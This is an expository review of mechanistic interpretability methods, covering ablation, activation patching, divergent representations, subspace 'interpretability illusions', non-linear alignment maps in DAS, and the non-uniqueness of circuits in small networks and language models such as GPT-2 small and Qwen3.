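A network's output may depend on a component's activation even when the network doesn't use that activation to carry information about the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives an example. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Its margin on each question was the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's. The experimenter selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers because zeroing them reduced this margin, or seemed likely to.

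Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also passed other checks that researchers find reassuring. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost perfectly. The subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings, and zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. A researcher could easily conclude from these results that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals.

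But replacing their activations with values from other questions changed the margin by about 1% at most, even when the other question had the opposite letter as its answer. The model therefore did not use these neurons to identify the right city or choose the letter. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference of 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Setting them to zero removed a constant offset that later components relied on, which also explains why the effect carried over so well to new questions. The neurons may still carry something that all the questions shared, such as a signal to answer with a letter, but only patching from prompts in other formats could show that.

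In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a processor from early home computers running three video games, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game still started. Removing some transistors stopped only one of the games. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game, though a researcher who reasoned as in a brain lesion study might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Damage to a part can therefore affect only one task even when the part's function is not specific to that task.

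One can defend ablation as answering a narrower question, which is whether a component matters under the conditions of the test. The 12 neurons and the transistors did matter under those conditions, but it is a mistake to name them after the behaviour that suffered. For neurons, patching in activations from other inputs checks whether the name is justified. This check does not always undermine the claim, since other neurons in the same paper, selected using two-step questions, did respond to such replacements.

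### Patching can create states that the network never enters

Activation patching copies values from real runs, but it can combine them into a state that no real run produces. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. Take the first coordinate from the activation $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$. The result, $(r, r)$, lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the disc, so no input in the class produces it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* to introduce what they call divergent representations. They prove that enough swaps of single coordinates will produce such states for any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

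Divergence is also common in practice. Grant and colleagues found it with three popular methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping subspaces found by a version of DAS. With each method, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

A divergent state may still be harmless. Its unnatural part may lie in directions that don't affect later layers. Or the combination of values may be new while each value stays within a range that has the same effect on later layers. For example, if a later layer uses only the sign of a variable, changing that variable from 2 to 5 makes no difference to the layer, even if 5 never normally occurs with the rest of the state.

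The harmful cases involve a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that adds up three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. None of the units can go below zero. Each class, A and B, has two natural activations. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes.

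| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed because both totals become positive. But the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would mistake the first result for evidence about how the network recognises class A.

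Hidden pathways can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network classified the altered state as class A until a separate context signal rose above 0.75, then switched its output to a third class. A signal at that level would not have caused this switch with any natural activation. An intervention can therefore look correct in every context a researcher has tried and still go wrong in another.

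As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS that pulls altered activations towards natural ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second, the counterfactual latent loss, is weighted by $\epsilon$ and measures how far the altered activation is from a target. The target is the average of natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values. If a swap in the addition network should produce a state with $x + y = 9$ and $z = 3$, the target is the average activation over ordinary inputs with those values.

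In a Llama-based language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty instead of the usual loss cut divergence along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions found this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

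Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell harmful from harmless divergence, and that their penalty reduces both. The target can also be unnatural. In the network in the table, the average of the two natural A activations gives a total of zero, so the network would not assign that average to class A. Staying close to an average therefore does not guarantee that an intervention uses the network's normal route. Checking which units become active is more direct, and would have exposed the problem in this example.

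Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from divergence depends on the claim, so divergence does not invalidate every result. Which pathway produces the output matters for explaining a model's ordinary behaviour, but may not matter to someone who only wants to control that output.

### Patching can work through a dormant direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a kind of hidden pathway that arises when researchers patch one direction instead of a whole component. An example with two coordinates shows how it works. Suppose the first coordinate is −1 or 1 depending on some feature of the input, but is causally disconnected, meaning that nothing later in the network uses it. The second coordinate is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every natural input, although the output equals whatever value it has.

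Let the base state be $(-1, 0)$ and the source state $(1, 0)$, and patch along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two axes. The source's value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds the difference, $\sqrt{2}$, times $v$:

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if the network used the feature. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, with a value of 0 in both runs. Copying the whole source state also leaves the output at 0. The original patch changes the output because it turns a difference in the disconnected coordinate into a change in the dormant one, which no natural input causes.

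Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The Name Mover Heads copy the right name after earlier heads send them a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying this signal in two places. One was the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0), which the signal has to pass through. The other was the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on the output.

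The table gives the average percentage reduction in the logit difference after a patch. At 100%, the model no longer prefers the correct name on average, and above 100% it prefers the repeated name. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to some later part of the model, so for patches there they removed the part of the direction that the three Name Mover Heads cannot read.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
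|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an "interpretability illusion", and expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

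The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that changes a fact a model has learned by making a small edit to one MLP's weights. Other researchers found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, ROME edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction. These interventions lose almost all their effect when their disconnected part is removed. Successfully editing a layer is therefore not good evidence that the layer stored the fact.

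### Is the subspace illusion an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Their most technical objection is that removing the disconnected part of a direction, which has no effect on the output, can also make a clearly faithful direction look illusory. They use a toy network from Makelov et al. that turns an input $x$ into the three values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the input to the output, and patching it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives 5, as it should. Wu and colleagues then remove the disconnected part of this direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with what remains gives only 1.8.

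However, this result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch for a direction of length one, and rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction in the toy network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, then passes their test as well, because the output depends on only one direction and both candidates reduce to it once the disconnected part is removed. We therefore cannot use the toy network to tell whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones. This problem need not arise in GPT-2 small, where the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one.

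Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction made GPT-2 small give the predicted wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, so it might work only for that pair.

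The second complaint does not apply to the IOI experiment, which tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates. As for the low success rate, Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often transmit a signal together. A component would then matter if intervening on it consistently removed nearly half of the logit difference, even if that intervention alone rarely changed the answer.

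The two sides disagree more about what to call the phenomenon than about GPT-2 small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found a direction that worked well in the residual stream (IIA of 70%) and hardly at all in the MLP (4%). Neither side thinks that this MLP normally supplies the information about name position. But Wu and colleagues think that when a patch works through a disconnected direction, this is a fact about the geometry of representations that interpretability methods ought to discover.

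The remaining dispute is partly about the choice of axes. In the two-coordinate example, one can instead describe the state by its values along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both values track the feature on natural inputs, and both affect the output, but their effects are equal and opposite. The original description has a disconnected direction and a dormant one, while the new description has two active directions that cancel out. The activations and the results of every patch are the same under both descriptions.

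Makelov and colleagues recognise this alternative but consider it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in so many MLPs. They also argue that boundaries between components such as heads and MLPs are meaningful because different components do different kinds of work. These reasons favour one description but do not prove the other false.

### Why learned directions can outperform the whole state

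Whichever description one prefers, it is odd for part of a state to have an effect that the whole lacks. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the change in a state from base to source, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

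and patching the whole state has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. If one splits the state into directions at right angles to each other, their effects add up to that of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. In the earlier example, patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by 1, patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by −1, and the whole state has an effect of 0.

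The largest effect that any single direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

and it belongs to the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. In the example, $\Delta = (2, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, so the maximum is 1 and the direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A search for the largest effect would thus select exactly the illusory direction. DAS usually comes close to such a search, because its standard loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable.

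Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. Directions trained with the standard loss had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was 1.6 to 3 times as large. When they started the search from the same directions but trained it to match the whole state's effect, the result was typically within about 3% of that effect. The excess therefore came mainly from the training objective, and it usually persisted on new examples of the same kind.

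Elsewhere in the network, they found that patching along learned directions had a significantly larger effect than copying whole states at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six small models. For one movie review, copying the whole state at a verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching along the learned direction had 86%. Over all locations, 58% of the extra effect disappeared when they held later attention weights at their original values. Much of the extra effect therefore came from making later positions attend more to the patched word, often where copying the whole state did not increase that attention.

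Comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole state is a simple check that would have raised doubts about the MLP direction in GPT-2 small. A moderately larger effect is not enough to reject a direction, though, since the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). The comparison also doesn't settle the dispute about cancelling signals, because it measures the total effect a location passes on, and two real signals with opposite effects would not show up in that total.

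### A flexible search can align almost any algorithm

The searches so far were limited to directions and flat subspaces. A more flexible search can find matches that depend even less on the network. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, DAS uses a rule called the alignment map to express a layer's activation in new coordinates, swaps the coordinates assigned to one of the algorithm's variables, and converts the result back. The alignment map in DAS is essentially a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated.

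Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
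- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to hold all the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

In the addition network from earlier, each input $(x, y, z)$ leaves a different activation at location $L$, so a sufficiently complicated map can work out the three numbers from the activation and label it with $x + y$. Another map can label the same activation with $y + z$. After a swap, each map converts the new label into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Both hypotheses therefore pass every swap, even if the network computes neither sum, because the maps compute the sums.

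The assumptions are not very demanding for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly give different activations for different inputs. The third assumption can fail in principle, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output. However, the proof shows only that a suitable map exists. A researcher might never find it from a limited set of examples, and it might fail on new inputs.

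Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and tested them on new examples. Their first task was the one with two pairs of shapes, but with vectors in place of the shapes. With rotations, the network matched the algorithm that checks each pair much less closely in the third layer, which suggests that the two intermediate results are no longer separately available there. With a more flexible, non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The same kind of map reached an IIA of more than 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

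Another experiment used Pythia language models on the IOI task. The algorithm's single intermediate variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order the second time or in reverse. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, though less accurately, and these models never learned the task.

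These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task. But one algorithm for the pairs task, which first copies one of the inputs, stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not complex enough to align it. In practice, a flexible search can therefore align many false hypotheses with a network, but not all of them.

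### Are the limits on the mapping principled?

The obvious response is to restrict the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to a problem Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the mapping to respect causes and counterfactuals, but the theorem suggests that this requirement is not enough.

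Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit checks whether the first pair matches, but works out the final answer from all four shapes in one step, so it never checks the second pair separately. But the second pair matches exactly when the first result and the final answer agree, so the second result can be deduced from them. If a mapping includes this deduction, the circuit counts as an implementation of the algorithm that checks both pairs.

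They are inclined to accept even this as an implementation in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use the mapping to control the circuit in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a good explanation should also let us predict what a system will do on new inputs. If a child solves the task by checking each pair and comparing the results, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the shapes. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this, because it may stop working when the inputs change. They therefore favour mappings that use states "native to how the system works".

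Linear maps are a plausible example. Attention heads and MLPs begin by applying linear operations to the residual stream, apart from rescaling, so they can easily use information that a linear map can isolate. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict the models' behaviour on changed versions of a task.

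But requiring the map to be linear can be too strict, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have learned representations that are clearly not linear. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, and they expect that the right restriction may differ between kinds of system. The theorem no longer applies when the map must be linear, but false positives still occur. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small was linear, and so were all the learned directions that outperformed the whole state.

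Prediction is a better-motivated requirement, because it does not assume how a network stores information. It rules out the results on untrained models, since an algorithm that solves the IOI task would incorrectly predict that these models give the right name. The algorithm has to predict the unaltered network's behaviour on different kinds of input, including its mistakes, because even the maps for untrained models worked on new examples of the same kind.

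Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that how different those inputs should be depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Their constraint is therefore principled for someone who wants to predict behaviour, but it does not identify the one algorithm that a network follows, because two algorithms that both solve a task will make the same predictions wherever the network also solves it.

In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a complex map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, so its score was uninformative. The fit of a linear map improved along with the model's own performance, which indicates that its score depended on something the model had learned. Running the same search on an untrained copy of a network can show how much of a score comes from the search itself. It does not show how complex a map should be, a question that Sutter and colleagues note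 researchers never settled for probes either.

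## How many different explanations of one behaviour can pass the same tests?

A flexible search can fit an algorithm to a network that does not follow it, but stricter tests might rule out all but one explanation. To check this, researchers have held a network, a behaviour and a set of criteria constant and looked for every explanation that meets the criteria. They can do this exhaustively only in tiny networks, but they have also searched for alternative explanations in language models.

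### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks to compute logic gates. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to state which simpler gates, such as AND and OR, the network combined to compute XOR, and which neurons computed them.

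Méloux and colleagues tested the two usual ways of finding an explanation. One of these, circuit-first search, starts by finding where in the network the computation happens. They listed every circuit in the network, tested each one by deleting everything outside it, and kept those that still computed XOR without error. For each neuron in these circuits, they then looked for logic gates that fitted its activations. A gate fits if some cut-off separates the activations for which the gate should output 1 from those for which it should output 0.

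Algorithm-first search starts with a combination of gates. Méloux and colleagues tried assigning its intermediate gates to different sets of neurons and kept the assignments with an IIA of 1, meaning every swap had the predicted result.

Circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all. Algorithm-first search tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect assignments, with at least one for each algorithm. The circuit count is on the high side because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is one connection that doesn't affect the answer.

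### One circuit, two sets of gates

A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how the interpretations multiply. Two neurons in its first hidden layer, here called P and Q, are most active when both inputs are 0, less active when exactly one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a low cut-off, each neuron computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. With a high cut-off, it computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0.

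| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q | P as NAND, Q as NOR | P as NOR, Q as NAND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Under both readings, XOR is 1 exactly when the NAND gate is 1 and the NOR gate is 0. But P and Q have opposite roles in the two readings, and the network's ordinary runs give no reason to prefer one reading over the other.

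Swapping activations could distinguish between them. Suppose a researcher runs the network on inputs 0 and 1, where the output is 1, but replaces P's activation with the one it has on inputs 1 and 1. If P computes NAND, its value changes from 1 to 0, so the output should become 0. If P computes NOR, its value is 0 in both cases, so the output should stay at 1. The result would rule out at least one explanation, but the circuit-first search did not include such swaps.

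This circuit has 24 valid interpretations, and some differ even less. Two of them assign the same gates to all the hidden neurons and differ only in the output gate. In one, the output is 1 whenever the first neuron in the last hidden layer is 0. In the other, the second neuron must also be 1. These gates give different outputs only when both neurons are 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs.

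The 159 assignments are stronger evidence than the 45,543 circuit interpretations because each assignment passed every swap. Swaps can also rule out many candidates. In the network that contains P and Q, only four of 56 formulas for XOR had a valid assignment. However, two locations can both pass because the activation at one determines the activation at the other. For example, if a second-layer neuron just repeats the value of a first-layer gate, swapping either has the same effect, and the two locations are stages of one mechanism.

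The rival interpretations of a single circuit are different accounts of the same activity. The 85 circuits, by contrast, are distinct sets of connections, each of which can compute XOR once the rest of the network is removed. Their ability to do so does not show which connections the intact network relies on.

### Do larger networks have fewer explanations?

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks, with between two and five neurons in each hidden layer. As the number of neurons increased, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. The circuit-first search may also have missed some valid explanations, because the larger networks had too many circuits to test and it considered only those that omitted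 more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations for each gate as they increased the number of gates a network learned at once from one to four, but no significant change beyond four. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks. The number of explanations rises with size and falls with the number of tasks, so we cannot use these trends to predict how many explanations to expect in a language model.

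Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The network had two layers of 128 neurons followed by several layers of three. They searched only the narrow final layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least as many. The problem therefore persists with realistic data. But the layers they searched were about as small as an XOR network, so the result provides little evidence about the wide layers.

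### Two circuits in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, which is far too many for an exhaustive search. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched for one circuit and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They gave each edge $e$ an adjustable probability $p_e$ of being kept. Gradient descent then minimised

$$\text{fidelity} + w_1 \cdot \text{sparsity} + w_2 \cdot \text{completeness} + w_3 \cdot \text{overlap}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

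where $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set already used, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights. The fidelity term favours circuits that perform the task, and the sparsity term favours small ones. The completeness term concerns the rest of the model, which should fail at the task without the circuit. The overlap term is the new one, and pushes the search away from edges in $R$.

On the IOI task, they found circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. They tested each circuit by setting all other edges to zero, and counted an answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the repeated one. Both circuits scored 100%. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit scored at least 91%.

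A and B are less different than the overlap of 4.1% suggests. Together they use most of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, and 64% of the components they use appear in both, so they differ mainly in the connections between components. The penalty also reduces their overlap. Without it, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that shared 18.5% of their edges.

How much the passing circuits differ also depends on the criterion for success. Using another search method, Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token with circuits trained only on the task. The least similar pair shared 34% of its edges in the first group and 6.4% in the second. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from aspects of the model's output that the IOI score does not measure.

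### Why adding edges can break a working circuit

When Chen and colleagues removed only A, the model's accuracy was 46.2%, no better than guessing between the two names. Removing only B gave 45.8%. The first result is surprising if B can do the task alone, since 93% of B's edges lie outside A.

One possible reason is that B cannot work without the 96 edges it shares with A. Another is that many of the roughly 30,000 edges in neither circuit lower the logit difference. Suppose A adds 3 to the difference, B also adds 3, and everything else subtracts 5. The full model then has a difference of 1, and A alone and B alone each have a difference of 3, so all three answer correctly. But without A the difference is 3 − 5 = −2, and the model gives the wrong name. Both reasons could apply, and restoring the shared edges to the model without A would help to distinguish their effects.

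Whatever the reason, removing either A or B alone makes the model fail, so this is not overdetermination, and B does not take over from A as a backup head would. The search made this result more likely, because its completeness term favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task.

### The counting argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues attribute the rival circuits to superposition. By this they mean that many edges add their contributions to the same residual stream, so different sets of edges can have the same total effect. For example, if three edges contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, the first edge alone has the same effect as the other two together.

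Their proof turns this into a counting problem. It assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution $s_e$ to the outputs on a set of test sentences, so the effect of a circuit $C$ is

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} s_e$$

The number of possible circuits grows extremely fast with the number of edges. If there are more circuits than distinguishable effects, at least two circuits must have almost the same effect. If there are enough more, some pair with almost the same effect will also share few edges. And if the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between the two circuits' effects will not change that answer.

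However, two circuits with the same effect could both be wrong. The proof rules this out only under the separate assumption that pruning leaves the model's logits nearly unchanged. Counting also gives a weak guarantee for a model as small as GPT-2 small. The proof defines an edge as the whole contribution of one head or MLP block, so the model has 156 edges (12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block). The number of distinguishable effects grows rapidly with the number of test sentences. Even if no single edge could change an output by more than the permitted error, the proof would guarantee two matching circuits only for about 20 output values, such as the logit differences on 20 sentences. Matching circuits may still be common, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

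### Is there a common core?

Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times on the IOI task. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the search does not converge on a common core.

The 11 shared edges are better evidence for a core than their small number suggests, because 20 random sets of edges as large as these circuits would almost certainly share none. The shared edges also scored over 90% on their own. Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of this core that still worked, and found three edges that scored 86.7%. These form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. Removing the three edges from the 20 circuits reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues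 excluded these edges from the search, it found no circuit that scored above 80%.

They nevertheless argue that none of the three edges is essential. Removing any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to between 31% and 32%, so the model usually scored the wrong name higher. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so the full model does not need the whole path. The loss after removing two must come from breaking other routes that run through the same edges.

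Chen and colleagues also split the IOI sentences by the order of the names. The right name comes first in one group, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and second in the other. For each group separately, they found sparse and accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. But a circuit that only has to handle one group could succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name the sentence repeats. It might therefore perform an easier function than the original circuits, in which case it would not be another realiser of the same function.

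### Do optimised masks find mechanisms or build them?

Chen and colleagues describe their circuits as "already present and active during standard model operation". The search changes none of the model's weights, which supports this view, but it sets about 32,500 switches to suit the task and turns most of them off. The remaining components then receive inputs unlike any they get in an ordinary run. High accuracy under these conditions shows that the weights can perform the task in this way, but not that the intact model does so.

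The three-edge circuit is a good reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues had classified its attention head as one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that normally lower the logit of the right name. In the intact model, the head attends to that name. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information about where to attend, so it weights all the words equally. If it still lowers the logits of the names it reads, it will lower the repeated name's logit most, because that name occurs twice. The circuit would then choose the right name because it occurs only once. This explanation needs testing, but it fits the circuit's connections and would account for a score well above chance.

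An untrained copy of GPT-2 small would also be a useful control here. A more direct test would run the full model and replace only the signals along circuit A's edges with those from a sentence that has a different answer, then do the same for circuit B. If the two circuits carry the answer in parallel, each replacement should move the output towards the other name by a predictable share.

Without such tests, Chen and colleagues have shown multiple realisation only in the sense that one set of weights can perform a task through different edges. They have not shown that several circuits perform it at once on an ordinary run.

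### Which neurons change "Scar" to "Simba"?

Researchers can also ask how many rival groups exist among a few selected neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. In one demonstration, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the lion who killed Simba's father. With 18 neurons associated with the film removed, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

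The demonstration showed that the group mattered. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons could have the same effect. It studies three smaller models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) and does not test the original 18 neurons.

The test used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Of 20 questions, 10 or 11 per model met the experiment's conditions, which included the model answering the question and both of its steps correctly. For each question, the experimenter selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer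 counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

Replacing all 12 activations flipped the answer to 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The experimenter then tested all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of each group.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | Questions with two separate flipping subsets |
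|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

So flipping the answer rarely required a full group, and in many cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it alone. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

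The effects of the neurons came fairly close to adding up, as in an ADDER gate, so separate subsets could each flip the answer without containing a complete copy of the mechanism. If two subsets each held a spare copy of the answer "Scar", replacing one would leave the other to supply it, and the answer would not flip. Suppose "Scar" leads "Simba" by 4 logits, and replacing any of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.9. Replacing any five neurons will then flip the answer, so the 12 contain many pairs of separate subsets that each do so. If the lead is 6 logits, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and a group of 12 cannot contain two separate sets of seven.

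The results fit this picture. Of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, 13 had separate flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. The paper calls this comparison exploratory, because the experimenter chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and the two groups of questions also differ in other ways. Simple addition explains only part of the result. Subsets had on average about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up their neurons' individual effects, so the contributions may overlap to some extent.

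Some of the effect was also unrelated to Simba. When the experimenter took the replacement activations from a different two-step question, the right answer's lead still typically fell by 85% to 92%. Replacing these neurons can therefore disrupt the answer without supplying the intermediate one. The experimenter also did not check whether the separate subsets made the models write the predicted answer. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen, four subsets passed that check, but they all shared two neurons.

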